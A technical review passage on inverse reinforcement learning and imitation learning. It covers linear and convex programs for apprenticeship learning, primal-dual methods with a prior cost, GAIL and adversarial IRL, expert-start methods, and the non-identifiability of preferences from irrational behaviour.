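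A third version of the game used a linear-programming solver for the planning step in each round. It could therefore combine its occupancy measures into a single ordinary policy, but it took more than eight hours on the largest grid. Syed, Bowling and Schapire suspect that the overhead of repeatedly calling the solver made it slow.

These experiments measured only computing time. The expert was optimal, and the learner received the expert's exact feature expectations. When the expert is not optimal, the linear program has the same guarantee as the game but can return a worse policy. The same researchers tested this with three drivers, each optimal for one feature and mediocre on the other two. They scored the learned policies under 10,000 random sets of true weights. The table shows average rewards, so higher is better.

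| Expert | Expert's reward | Game | Linear program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives fast | 8.25 | 9.83 | 8.84 |
| Avoids collisions | 6.32 | 8.76 | 7.26 |
| Stays on the road | 7.49 | 9.74 | 8.12 |

They attribute the difference to ties. Suppose an expert always takes a road with feature values $(1,0)$, and another road has values $(1,0.5)$. No road beats the expert on the first feature, so the best possible $B$ is zero, and both roads achieve it. The linear program can therefore return either, although the second can only be better. In the game, multiplicative updates never reduce a weight to exactly zero, so the second feature always has some weight and the solver always picks the better road. A second linear program that holds $B$ at its best value and maximises the total of all the features could fix this example.

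The linear program and the game both still need the transition probabilities. The linear program also needs a variable for every state-action pair, which becomes impossible for a car with many sensors because each new measurement multiplies the number of states.

### A convex program that samples its constraints

In lecture slides, Cevher (2025) lists poor scalability as a weakness of IRL, and notes that the adversarial neural-network methods that avoid repeated RL are unstable to train. Kamoutsi, Banjac and Lygeros (2022), in *Stochastic convex optimization for provably efficient apprenticeship learning*, looked for a method that would handle large problems and still have a guarantee. They let each feature's weight lie anywhere between −1 and 1, so the designer no longer has to know the signs. The worst weights are then 1 on every feature where the learner's total is above the expert's and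 −1 wherever it is below, which makes the worst-case gap equal to the sum of the absolute differences:

$$\min_{\rho\ge 0}\ \sum_{i=1}^{k}\Big|\sum_{s,a}\rho(s,a)\phi_i(s,a)-\hat\mu_{E,i}\Big|\quad\text{subject to the flow constraints.}$$

This is a convex program, so any local minimum is a global minimum. Without the signs, though, the learner goes back to matching features. In the four-road example, an even mixture of A and B and the mixture of C and D both have an objective of zero, while always taking D has an objective of 0.4. Kamoutsi and colleagues note that a similar analysis works for non-negative weights, which would restore the one-sided objective.

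To make the program manageable, they write $\rho$ as a weighted combination of a small number $d$ of fixed patterns of visits, so the learner only has to find $d$ numbers. Such a combination may break the flow constraints or contain negative visits, so they replace the flow and non-negativity constraints with penalties that grow with the total violation. Computing the penalties exactly would require checking every state, so each step of the algorithm samples one state and one state-action pair at random and estimates the slope of the objective from those. The learner takes many small steps in the direction that reduces the objective and averages the results.

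Because the penalties allow some violation, the final $\rho$ may not be the occupancy measure of any policy. The learner sets negative entries to zero and reads off a policy in the usual way. Kamoutsi and colleagues prove that the total difference between this policy's real visits and $\rho$ is at most

$$\frac{2\times(\text{total negative visits})+(\text{total flow violation})}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma=0.99$, a flow violation of 0.01 could therefore shift the visits by up to 1, out of a total of 100.

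The number of steps and the number of demonstrations in their guarantee do not depend directly on the number of states. But the guarantee compares the learner only with policies that the chosen patterns can describe, and it adds a penalty for any violation of the constraints. If the patterns cannot describe behaviour similar to the expert's, the learner may do poorly however long it runs. The random sampling must also favour the states and actions where the patterns are large, or the bound becomes much looser.

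The constants are also large. For 64 features that each mark one region of the grid, and $\gamma=0.99$, the error bound contains the accuracy parameter $\varepsilon$ multiplied by more than a million. The required number of steps grows roughly as $1/\varepsilon^4$, so halving $\varepsilon$ requires about 16 times as many steps. These figures show how the work scales but are far too pessimistic for planning a computation, and the paper has no experiments.

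The method also returns a policy without a cost, so if the environment changes, there is no cost from which to compute a new policy. However, using occupancy measures makes it easy to add other requirements. For instance, an engineer could limit expected fuel use by adding one linear constraint.

### Adding a prior cost

The same three researchers also developed a version that keeps the cost in the problem. *Efficient Performance Bounds for Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations* (2021) restricts the cost to weighted averages of known cost functions and searches for the cost and the policy together. Junca and Leiva extended this approach to any convex class of costs and added a prior cost $\hat c$, the designer's rough guess.

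They start from the feasible cost set, in which the slack $A(s,a)=c(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)V(s')-V(s)$ is never negative and is zero wherever the expert goes. If the expert makes mistakes, the cost class may contain no such cost, or only useless ones such as zero. Junca and Leiva therefore allow positive slack along the expert's path but charge for it:

$$\min_{c,V}\ \alpha\|c-\hat c\|_2^2+\sum_{s,a}\rho_E(s,a)A(s,a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad A(s,a)\ge 0.$$

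Here and below, visits are scaled to sum to 1. At the solution, the second term is the expert's excess cost over an optimal policy. The parameter $\alpha$ reflects how much the designer trusts the prior relative to the expert.

Attaching a multiplier $\rho(s,a)\ge 0$ to each constraint turns this into a min-max problem:

$$\min_{c,V}\ \max_{\rho\ge 0}\ \alpha\|c-\hat c\|_2^2+\sum_{s,a}\big(\rho_E(s,a)-\rho(s,a)\big)A(s,a).$$

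The multipliers are the apprentice's visits. One player chooses a cost function that makes the expert's cost low compared with the apprentice's, and the other chooses visits with a low cost. With $\alpha=0$, this is Syed and Schapire's game with a different class of costs. The function $V$ enforces the flow constraints.

In their experiments, Junca and Leiva let every entry of the cost take any value between −1 and 1. We can then solve for the cost by hand, as long as none of its entries reaches those limits. For given visits, the minimising cost is $\hat c+(\rho-\rho_E)/(2\alpha)$, which raises the prior cost wherever the apprentice goes more often than the expert and lowers it wherever the apprentice goes less often. Substituting this back leaves the apprentice with the problem

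$$\min_\rho\ \sum_{s,a}\rho(s,a)\hat c(s,a)+\frac{1}{4\alpha}\sum_{s,a}\big(\rho(s,a)-\rho_E(s,a)\big)^2.$$

The apprentice optimises the designer's prior guess, with a penalty for departing from the expert. As $\alpha$ grows from near zero, the apprentice goes from copying the expert to optimising only the prior. Suppose the prior in the four-road example weights the two features equally. With $\alpha=1$, the apprentice takes D on 27% of trips and divides the rest between A and B. Once $\alpha$ reaches 3.75, it always takes D.

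The exact solution is never worse than the expert under the prior cost. But if the prior is wrong, the solution can be worse than the expert under the true cost, which the earlier guarantees rule out up to a tolerance.

### Small steps instead of full solutions

Junca and Leiva solve the min-max problem by stochastic mirror descent, in which each player takes a small step at every iteration and neither ever solves an MDP. The average versions of the main steps are

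$$c\leftarrow c-\eta\,[\,2\alpha(c-\hat c)+\rho_E-\rho\,],\qquad \rho\leftarrow\rho\,e^{-\eta' A},$$

where $\eta$ and $\eta'$ are small step sizes. The algorithm then clips the costs to lie between −1 and 1 and rescales the visits to add up to 1. The second step is a multiplicative update like Syed and Schapire's, applied to visits instead of feature weights. State-action pairs with a high slack are costly mistakes, so the apprentice gradually stops using them. If the apprentice visits a state more often than its arrivals there allow, $V$ falls in that state, which raises the slack and reduces the visits.

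The algorithm estimates these steps from samples. It must be able to draw a next state for any state-action pair, and to draw state-action pairs from the expert's occupancy measure. It returns the average over all iterations.

Junca and Leiva measure accuracy by the duality gap, which is how much the two players together could still gain by each responding perfectly to the other. To bring the expected gap down to $\epsilon$, their theorem requires a number of iterations of order

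$$\max\left\{\frac{\alpha^2|S|^3|A|^2}{\epsilon^2},\ \frac{|S||A|\log(|S||A|)}{\epsilon^2}\right\},$$

where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. On the 128 by 128 grid with $\alpha=0.1$, the first numerator is about 700 billion and the second is about 730,000. Adding the prior therefore makes the bound roughly a million times larger. Each iteration is much cheaper than solving an MDP, but the theorem offers little reassurance for large problems. The step sizes it prescribes were also too small to use, so Junca and Leiva ran their experiments with larger ones.

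One experiment involved a shop that can hold 15 units and faces random demand averaging 10 units per period. Ordering a unit costs 3, holding one costs 0.5, and each sale brings in 15. The best policy restocks to 14 units. The expert behaved as if ordering a unit cost 5 and holding one cost 8, and so kept much less stock. The prior put the ordering cost at 4, the holding cost at 2 and the revenue per sale at 14. With $\alpha=0.1$, the apprentice's policy matched the best one except at the five highest stock levels.

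This is an impressive policy given a poor expert and a rough prior, but it doesn't seem to follow from the learned cost. Junca and Leiva summarised that cost by fitting the three numbers to it, and got 3.4 for ordering, 2.3 for holding and 14.1 for sales. A shop with either those costs or the prior's should restock to 12 units. The fit may have left out something important, or the algorithm's approximations may have helped by chance.

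In another test, Junca and Leiva kept the same expert and used the true cost as the prior. As they raised $\alpha$ from 0 to 0.5, the learned cost moved closer to the true one. The apprentice outperformed the expert throughout, and its performance hardly changed with $\alpha$. Since an exact solution at $\alpha=0$ would copy the expert, approximation error may account for some of this improvement too. When they instead used an optimal expert and added errors to the prior, the learned cost moved further from the true one as the errors grew.

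Junca and Leiva also compared their large class of costs with weighted averages of three known functions, for ordering, holding and sales. The algorithm converged faster with only three weights to find. But the full class led to cheaper policies in larger versions of the shop problem, even though the true cost depends only on those three quantities. They suggest that the larger class adapts better to the errors introduced by sampling.

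For a grid with obstacles and goals, Junca and Leiva created an imperfect expert by stopping a linear-programming solver early. The prior correctly marked a random half of the obstacles and half of the goals, and was zero everywhere else. With a moderate $\alpha$, the learned cost was near zero in most ordinary cells and picked out the main obstacles. If $\alpha$ was too large, the learned cost began to miss obstacles that were absent from the prior and rare in the demonstrations. With $\alpha$ at 0.001 or 0.005, the apprentice behaved much as it did without a prior, but its learned cost was closer to the true one. They could see which values worked because they knew the true cost, and they leave open how to choose $\alpha$ without it.

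## Learning the policy directly as the dual of cost recovery

Junca and Leiva's algorithm avoids solving MDPs, but it stores a number for every state-action pair, so it cannot handle a robot with hundreds of sensor readings. In 2016, Ho and Ermon questioned the need to recover a cost. Researchers often judge an IRL algorithm by the policy that RL produces from its cost. Finding that policy directly could save work, so Ho and Ermon first worked out which policy it is.

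### What RL makes of a recovered cost

They start from maximum causal entropy IRL and add a penalty $\psi(c)$, which makes some costs less attractive than others:

$$\tilde c=\arg\max_c\Big\{\min_\pi\big[J_c(\pi)-H(\pi)\big]-J_c(\pi_E)-\psi(c)\Big\},$$

where $H$ is the causal entropy. Under a good cost, no policy does much better than the expert, even with a bonus for randomness. RL then finds the policy that minimises $J_{\tilde c}(\pi)-H(\pi)$. Ho and Ermon proved that, when there are finitely many states and actions, this policy is

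$$\tilde\pi=\arg\min_\pi\big[\psi^*(\rho_\pi-\rho_E)-H(\pi)\big],\qquad \psi^*(x)=\max_c\Big[\sum_{s,a}x(s,a)c(s,a)-\psi(c)\Big].$$

The function $\psi^*$ is the convex conjugate of $\psi$. We can think of it as the best score available to an adversary who tries to show that the learner differs from the expert. The adversary chooses a cost $c$ and scores the amount by which the learner's total cost exceeds the expert's, minus $\psi(c)$. The best score therefore measures how far the learner's visits are from the expert's. For example, if $\psi(c)$ is $\alpha$ times the sum of the squared costs, then $\psi^*$ is the sum of the squared differences in visits divided by $4\alpha$. Junca and Leiva used the same penalty for their apprentice's departures from the expert.

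To see why the theorem holds, write the problem as one function of the learner's visits and the cost:

$$L(\rho,c)=\sum_{s,a}\big(\rho(s,a)-\rho_E(s,a)\big)c(s,a)-\psi(c)-H(\rho).$$

The learner chooses a policy to minimise $L$, and the adversary chooses a cost to maximise it. In IRL the adversary chooses first and RL responds, whereas in the direct problem the learner chooses first and the adversary responds. $L$ is convex in the visits and concave in the cost, so by a minimax theorem both orders give the same value. The direct policy and the IRL cost $\tilde c$ therefore form a saddle point, where neither player can do better by changing its choice alone. So the direct policy is a best response to $\tilde c$, as is RL's policy by definition. Causal entropy is strictly concave in the visits, so the best response is unique and the two policies are the same.

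The last step fails without the entropy bonus. In the three-road example, equal bonuses for A and B made every split of trips between them optimal, so RL could return any split. With the entropy bonus, RL always divides those trips evenly.

### Costs as prices for mismatched visits

Suppose $\psi$ is zero for every cost. The adversary can then gain without limit from any difference in visits, so the learner has to match the expert exactly:

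$$\max_\rho\ H(\rho)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\rho(s,a)=\rho_E(s,a)\ \text{ for every } s,a.$$

Each constraint in a problem like this has a multiplier, which acts as a penalty for violating it. Here the multipliers are the costs $c(s,a)$. IRL looks for costs under which a learner that is free to go anywhere chooses to match the expert's visits.

Maximum entropy IRL finds these Lagrange multipliers by making small corrections to the weights, a method Gleave and Toyer identify as dual ascent. Dual ascent works well when the problem with fixed multipliers is easy to solve, but in IRL that problem is a full RL problem.

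Duality also explains potential shaping. The visits of any policy already satisfy one flow constraint per state, so the matching constraints are partly redundant and their Lagrange multipliers are not unique. On the 128 by 128 grid, the 16,384 flow constraints correspond to the 16,384 potentials that we can choose freely.

If the expert never takes some action, as with the commuter who always took route A, no finite cost is high enough to rule that action out. The expert's own policy is still the solution to the direct problem.

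### How many costs to allow

Exact matching is impractical in large environments. A recording of 1,000 steps covers at most 1.5% of the grid's 65,536 state-action pairs, and a learner that matched it exactly could never use the others. Exact matching also requires one constraint for every pair, which is far too many for a robot whose state is a list of continuous measurements.

The penalty can also restrict the costs to a class if it is zero inside the class and infinite outside. Ho and Ermon show that this gives the older apprenticeship algorithms, with an added entropy bonus. If the costs are weighted sums of features and the weight vector has length at most 1, $\psi^*$ is the distance between the learner's and the expert's feature expectations, which Abbeel and Ng minimise. If the weights are non-negative and add up to 1, $\psi^*$ is the largest amount by which the learner's expectation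 for any feature exceeds the expert's, which Syed and Schapire minimise.

These problems are much easier, but the adversary cannot detect differences in anything the features do not record, such as how closely a car passes cyclists.

Ho and Ermon wanted a penalty that allows any pattern of costs but can still be estimated from samples. Their choice requires every cost to be negative and charges

$$\psi_{GA}(c)=\sum_{s,a}\rho_E(s,a)\,g\big(c(s,a)\big),\qquad g(x)=-x-\log(1-e^x).$$

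The charge for a pair that the expert visits is lowest at a cost of −0.69 and rises in both directions, without limit as the cost approaches zero. If we put this penalty into the formula for the conjugate, the terms $\rho_E c$ cancel. Writing $D=e^c$ leaves

$$\psi_{GA}^*(\rho_\pi-\rho_E)=\max_{0<D<1}\sum_{s,a}\big[\rho_\pi(s,a)\log D(s,a)+\rho_E(s,a)\log(1-D(s,a))\big].$$

This is the score of a classifier that estimates the probability $D$ that a state-action pair came from the learner. The best classifier has $D=\rho_\pi/(\rho_\pi+\rho_E)$. Its score, apart from a constant, is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two sets of visits, which is zero only when they are identical.

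| Costs the adversary may use | What the learner minimises, apart from the entropy bonus |
|---|---|
| Any cost, free of charge | Nothing, because it must match every visit exactly |
| Feature weights of length at most 1 | Distance between feature expectations |
| Non-negative feature weights that add up to 1 | Largest excess on any feature |
| Any negative cost, with a charge based on the expert's visits | Jensen-Shannon divergence between visits |

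This classifier could in theory memorise the demonstrations, which would recreate the problem of exact matching. But because it is a neural network, it tends to give similar scores to similar pairs, so the learner is also rewarded for pairs close to the expert's.

A learner that matches the expert's visits exactly has the same total cost as the expert under any cost function, whether or not the designer chose good features. Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr (2026), in *Matching Multiple Experts*, give a bound for a single agent whose match is only approximate. If visits are scaled to add up to 1 and the learner's differ from the expert's by a total of $\epsilon$, then under any cost between −1 and 1 the learner's total cost is at most $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$ above the expert's. With $\gamma=0.99$, a difference of 0.01 can add at most 1 to the total cost. But the learner also has to copy the expert's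 mistakes, such as never taking road D.

### Small policy steps against a linear cost

*Model-Free Imitation Learning with Policy Optimization* (Ho, Gupta and Ermon, 2016) keeps the linear costs but removes the inner loop. It adjusts the parameters $\theta$ of a neural-network policy to minimise the worst gap between learner and expert, $\max_c[J_c(\pi)-J_c(\pi_E)]$. The gradient of this gap equals the gradient of the learner's expected cost when the cost $c$ that attains the maximum is held fixed. Each round therefore has three steps.

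1. Run the current policy and record its feature expectations.
2. Set the weights to $w=(\mu(\pi)-\hat\mu_E)/\|\mu(\pi)-\hat\mu_E\|_2$, the worst weights of length 1.
3. Take a small step against the policy gradient, $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,Q(s,a)]$, where $Q(s,a)$ is the total cost that usually follows action $a$ in state $s$ under the current policy.

The weights point in the same direction as in Abbeel and Ng's projection version. Their learner would now solve an MDP, but this one only makes costly actions a little less likely. It doesn't need transition probabilities because it estimates $Q$ from its own runs. It also doesn't need to keep earlier policies, because if it takes road A slightly too often, it shifts only a few trips to road B. A solver that compared the expert only with its latest policy would alternate between the two roads.

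Policy gradient estimates are very noisy, and too large a step can ruin the policy. Ho and colleagues therefore adapted trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), an RL method that limits how much the action probabilities can change in one step. The learner has to recompute the worst weights many times within each step, but it can reuse the same recorded runs. In one test a step took 8 to 9 seconds, no longer than a step of ordinary RL.

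A linear program is guaranteed to find the best policy in a finite MDP, but the new method may stop at a local optimum because a neural network's performance is not a convex function of its parameters. On 64 by 64 grids, its policies performed at least 98% as well as those from the linear program. On a larger grid with 65,536 states, it took about 4 minutes and the linear program took about 10. These tests computed the gradients exactly, so they do not show how well the method works with noisy gradients.

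The hardest test was a highway simulation in which the learner received 610 numbers from simulated range sensors instead of the positions of all the cars. Ho and colleagues report that its driving resembled the human demonstrations "qualitatively and quantitatively". That seems overstated for the evasive style, in which the human averaged 149.5 km/h and the learner 110.4. An older method that had the full state and a model of the road averaged 150.1.

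### Generative adversarial imitation learning

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon published later in 2016, replaces the linear cost with the classifier. Its name comes from generative adversarial networks, a 2014 technique in which one network produces images and another, the discriminator, is trained to distinguish them from real ones. In GAIL, the policy replaces the image generator. Each round runs the policy, updates the discriminator $D$ with one gradient step, and then takes one TRPO step with $\log D(s,a)$ as the cost.

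Suppose the expert divides trips evenly between roads A and B, while the learner takes A, B and C a third of the time each. The best discriminator gives trips on A and B each a probability of 0.4 of coming from the learner, and trips on C a probability of 1. The costs are therefore −0.92 for A and B and 0 for C, so the learner starts to avoid C.

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole on a cart to running with a humanoid that has 376 measurements and 17 controls. They trained the experts with TRPO on the true cost and gave the learners recordings of about 50 steps each. They compared GAIL with behavioural cloning and with the policy-gradient method under either Abbeel and Ng's linear costs or Syed and Schapire's. The table shows average rewards for the smallest set of demonstrations (higher is better).

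| Task | Recordings | Cloning | Abbeel and Ng's costs | Syed and Schapire's costs | GAIL | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4 | −494 | 734 | 1,008 | 4,516 | 4,463 |
| Hopper | 4 | 51 | 3,572 | 3,065 | 3,614 | 3,571 |
| Walker | 4 | 32 | 3,648 | 4,946 | 4,878 | 6,717 |
| Ant | 4 | 1,612 | −2,053 | −5,744 | 3,187 | 4,228 |
| Humanoid | 80 | 1,397 | 5,093 | 5,096 | 10,201 | 9,575 |

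A random policy scores −70 on Ant, which shows how badly a linear cost can fail. Cloning scored best on only one task, Reacher, in which a two-jointed arm moves to a target. With four recordings, cloning scored −11, compared with −67 for GAIL and −43 for random actions. An entropy bonus raised GAIL's score to −32. Ho and Ermon set the bonus to zero on the other eight tasks.

GAIL needs few demonstrations but a lot of interaction with the environment. The smallest humanoid dataset had about 4,000 state-action pairs, and the learner generated 75 million of its own. According to Ho and Ermon, this is comparable to the amount TRPO needed to train the expert from the true cost, so GAIL replaces many RL runs with roughly one.

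### Adversarial imitation in 2025 and 2026

GAIL led to many related methods, but later researchers often found it hard to train. The survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) explains that small changes in the discriminator's output can cause very large changes in the policy's gradient. One response has been to change how the learner turns the discriminator's output into a reward. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) used an automated search to find a conversion that outperformed GAIL's on simulated robots and simple video games.

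Stable training doesn't guarantee good behaviour, though. *KlaskTron-IL* (2026), a benchmark based on a table game played with a peg and a ball, trained GAIL with several measures to stabilise it. The learner played poorly, even though the discriminator was right only 55% to 60% of the time, which is close to guessing and might suggest that the learner had nearly matched the expert. The discriminator's scores still closely tracked the distance between the peg and the ball, and the expert's own reward included a term for that distance. A designer could therefore use a discriminator to find good features even when the policy it trains is bad.

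A handwritten cost may work better than GAIL if a designer can write a suitable one. *LocoMuJoCo* (2026) compared GAIL with a handwritten reward for tracking recorded human movements, using 12 recordings and a simulated Unitree H1 humanoid. The median error in joint position was about 1.8 times as large with GAIL as with the handwritten reward. The benchmark includes GAIL mainly for comparison and as a starting point for hybrid methods. Tracking suits this task because the robot repeats a fixed movement, as the helicopter did in the airshows.

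Highway driving has no fixed path to track. *Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Bhattacharyya, Wulfe and colleagues, 2020) uses GAIL to make simulated drivers behave like those in real highway recordings. All the cars share one policy so that they can learn to interact, and a handwritten reward term supplies knowledge about driving.

Imitation is harder when several learners act together. *Generative adversarial imitation learning for robot swarms* (2026) reports good imitation when the task was to gather and the demonstrations came from trained policies, but little improvement over random starting policies when the task was to spread out. Bergerault and colleagues prove that even a perfect match can be unsafe when other agents pursue their own goals. Suppose the expert drivers never block one another, so the recordings contain no blocked roads.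 A learner could match every recorded visit and still respond so badly to a blocked road that other drivers gain by causing one. In the worst case, the loss grows in proportion to $1/(1-\gamma)$, as fast as any loss can. This problem does not arise if the experts play an equilibrium that visits every state, because exact matching then recovers the equilibrium.

*Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) studies a learner that fits a model of the environment and searches over rewards. Its theoretical analysis finds that cloning is preferable when the expert follows a simple, deterministic rule in a complicated, highly random environment, because cloning doesn't have to learn the environment. *FAIL* (2026) applies the adversarial approach to image generation, the field where it originated.

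### What remains in the discriminator

Once GAIL's learner matches the expert, the best discriminator cannot distinguish them, so $D$ is one half for every pair that either of them visits. All those pairs therefore have the same cost, −0.69. On the three roads, A and B would cost the same, and C could have any cost because neither the learner nor the expert takes it. If the network also gave C a value of one half, every policy would be optimal, as under a cost of zero. The duality theorem does not prevent this, because it relies on the entropy bonus that Ho and Ermon usually set to zero.

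Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to keep a cost that would still work after the environment changed. In their method, adversarial IRL, the discriminator estimates the probability that a pair came from the expert and must have the form

$$D(s,a)=\frac{e^{f(s,a)}}{e^{f(s,a)}+\pi(a\mid s)}.$$

The learner's own action probability $\pi(a\mid s)$ is known, so training only has to find $f$, which acts as a reward. When the learner matches the expert, $D$ is again one half, but that now requires $f(s,a)=\log\pi_E(a\mid s)$. The discriminator therefore retains some information, but only what is in the expert's policy. With the sign flipped, $f$ is the stand-in cost $-\log\pi$, which led the learner to press the wrong buttons after the swap.

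Fu and colleagues therefore split $f$ into a reward $g$ that depends only on the state and a potential $h$:

$$f(s,a,s')=g(s)+\gamma h(s')-h(s).$$

In the two-state example, $f$ is −0.34 for choosing state 2 and −1.24 for choosing state 1. The formula gives these values when $g$ is 0 in state 1 and 1 in state 2, and $h$ is 12.4 in state 1 and 13.4 in state 2. A designer can then discard $h$ and keep $g$, which is the true reward and still works after the buttons are swapped.

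The split is guaranteed to find the true reward only under the conditions described earlier, which include links that connect every state. Gleave and Toyer note that a grid fails this condition if every move leads to a neighbouring cell. The cells then divide into two groups, like the black and white squares of a chessboard, with no link between them. Adding an action for staying put fixes this. They could not determine whether standard robot simulations meet the condition. They also point out that the theory describes the end point of training but doesn't prove that training reaches it.

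Fu and colleagues tested whether the rewards transfer. They trained a simulated four-legged "ant" to run, then shrank and disabled two of its legs. Under a new policy trained on the learned state reward, the ant turned to face forwards and crawled with its back legs, scoring 130. The policy from GAIL scored −59 on the damaged ant, and a policy trained on the true reward scored 316. In a maze task, only the agent trained on the state reward reliably reached its goal after the wall had moved.

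Restricting the reward to depend only on the state can greatly reduce performance when the dynamics stay the same. On HalfCheetah, adversarial IRL scored 1,840 with an unrestricted reward, slightly above the expert's 1,811. With a state-only reward it scored 892, below the 988 that Fu and colleagues list for random actions. On the undamaged ant, the score fell less, from 1,239 to 1,089.

### Starting from the expert's states

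Small policy steps remove the need for repeated RL runs, but the learner still has to explore. Suppose a task has 20 steps with four actions at each, and each of the roughly 1.1 trillion action sequences leads to a different state. *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that even if the current cost is low only along the expert's path, ordinary RL may have to try nearly all the other sequences to learn that they are worse.

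The demonstrations show which states are worth reaching. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023) start the learner's practice runs from those states. One of their algorithms learns a separate policy for each time step, beginning with the last. For each step, it places the learner in a state the expert reached at that time, tries a random action, and then follows the policies already learned for the later steps. For long tasks, another version learns a single policy by starting each practice run at a random point in a demonstration.

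With a normal start, the number of interactions can grow in the worst case as $|A|^T$, where $|A|$ is the number of actions and $T$ the number of steps. With expert starts, each round needs a number of order

$$\frac{T^3|A|^2}{\epsilon^2},$$

multiplied by a logarithmic term that depends on how many policies and rewards the learner considers. Here $\epsilon$ is the training error.

This saving weakens the guarantee, because the learner practises in the expert's states and not in the states its own mistakes lead to. Its total loss can grow as $\epsilon T^2$, like the bound for behavioural cloning, whereas the bound for ordinary IRL grows in proportion to $T$. Swamy and colleagues prove that this worst case does occur.

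The learner still has an advantage over cloning, because it sees the consequences of its actions. For example, an expert might always drive in the middle of a three-lane road where only the bottom lane is dangerous. If the learner's policy for the second step sometimes swerves down, the learner finds through practice that moving to the top lane on the first step is safer. A clone would copy the expert by staying in the middle on the first step, and would sometimes end up in the bottom lane on the second.

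To limit the compounding errors, Swamy and colleagues mix the two kinds of start in a method called FILTER. They tested it on simulated robots with 25 demonstrations. Behavioural cloning already matches the expert with that many, so in the walking tasks they made the problem harder by sometimes replacing the learner's action with a random one. FILTER learned faster than an improved version of GAIL in four of the five environments. Expert starts worked best when used half the time for walking and every time in large mazes, where exploration is hardest.

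The method also requires that the learner can be reset to any state. Most simulators allow this, but nobody can put a real car into the middle of a recorded overtaking manoeuvre at full speed. *Accelerating Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Expert Bootstrapping* (Wu and Choudhury, 2024) avoids resets by adding the expert's transitions to the learner's stored training experience and using the expert's actions when estimating future rewards. Its learner reached 70% of the expert's performance 2 to 18 times faster than ordinary maximum entropy IRL, depending on the task.

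Ho and Ermon had suggested another shortcut, starting GAIL from a cloned policy. *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) extends this idea by pretraining the reward as well as the policy. It reports better results than earlier methods, including FILTER, on eight simulated control tasks.

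## Experts who make mistakes or who are teaching

Every method for recovering a cost from behaviour assumes a rule for how the expert chooses actions given the cost. Ng and Russell's linear program assumes that the expert is optimal. Bayesian IRL and maximum causal entropy IRL assume that the expert makes random errors, with costlier errors less likely. The economic models that Rawat and Rust survey also assume that people maximise their expected reward.

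If the rule is wrong, more data will not help. Suppose the person pressing the "stay" and "switch" buttons prefers state 2 but wrongly believes that each button does what the other does, and never notices the mistake. This person keeps ending up in state 1. A learner that assumes the person understands the buttons will infer that state 1 has the lower cost, and further recordings will make it more confident. Under the maximum causal entropy model, it infers a cost difference of −1 when the true difference is 1.

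Abbeel and Ng's guarantee still holds despite this mistake because it depends only on the expert's feature expectations, not the reasons behind them. But the guarantee is only that the learner will do about as well as the expert, which here means ending up in state 1 too.

### Any cost fits some planner

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) consider whether a learner could work out the rule and the cost together. They describe a person as a pair made up of a cost and a "planner", which turns any cost into a policy. A pair fits the person if its planner, given its cost, returns the person's actual policy. They assume the learner knows the whole policy and the environment, to set aside the problem of limited data.

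If the planner can be anything, every cost fits every policy. For any policy $\pi$, we can define a planner that ignores the cost and always returns $\pi$, so any cost paired with it is consistent with $\pi$. With a perfect expert, watching more environments can reduce the ambiguity. It need not help here, because such a planner can reproduce the person's behaviour in the new environments too.

A learner without further assumptions also cannot rule out large losses. Let $D$ be the difference between the best and worst policies under the cost that separates them most. For any policy, the loss under this cost and the loss under its negative add up to $D$, so one of them is at least $D/2$. Armstrong and Mindermann take this bound from earlier work on corrupted rewards.

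When many theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs it. The table lists five pairs that fit a person who always chooses state 2. The last column shows what a competent assistant would do if it minimised that pair's cost for the person.

| Planner | Cost | Assistant's choice |
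|---|---|---|
| Minimises long-run cost | 0 in state 1, −1 in state 2 | State 2 |
| Ignores the cost and always chooses state 2 | 0 everywhere | Either state |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate cost | −1 for choosing state 2, 0 otherwise | State 2 |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate cost | 1 for choosing state 2, 0 otherwise | State 1 |
| Maximises long-run cost | 0 in state 1, 1 in state 2 | State 1 |

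The middle three pairs are degenerate, because they only restate the policy. A short program can build any of them from the policy, and another can recover the policy from any pair that fits, by applying the planner to the cost. No pair that fits can therefore be much simpler than the policy, so the degenerate pairs are always almost as simple as the simplest pair.

The last pair reverses the sign of the sensible cost in the first row, and its planner reverses it back, which takes only a little extra code. We therefore cannot use simplicity to distinguish what a person wants from what they most want to avoid.

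In the two-state example, the sensible pair is also short. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that for real people it is much longer than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify how strongly each bias affects each decision. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The policy also doesn't determine which decisions count as mistakes. People from different cultures disagree about this, and the same person may give different answers depending on the order of the questions.

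This part of the argument is a conjecture. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the sensible pair is written as a single character. The results assume a language in which basic operations, such as changing a sign, are short. Counting running time as well as length does not remove the problem. Requiring the planner and the cost to be equally complex probably doesn't either, since one degenerate pair could cover some states and another the rest.

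### Assumptions and evidence that could help

People often agree about one another's wishes and mistakes, so they must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and hope that a few of them, combined with enough data, would be sufficient for the task. In the table, assuming that people do better than chance at getting what they want would rule out the last two pairs. Assuming that the person cares about something would rule out the pair with zero cost.

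Assumptions can also come from knowledge of particular biases. Owain Evans and colleagues inferred people's preferences together with biases such as short-sighted planning. Later researchers trained a flexible planner that started close to noisy rationality and adapted to a systematically irrational agent. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) considers how people's attention affects their choices. All these approaches can go wrong if a person has a bias that the model cannot represent.

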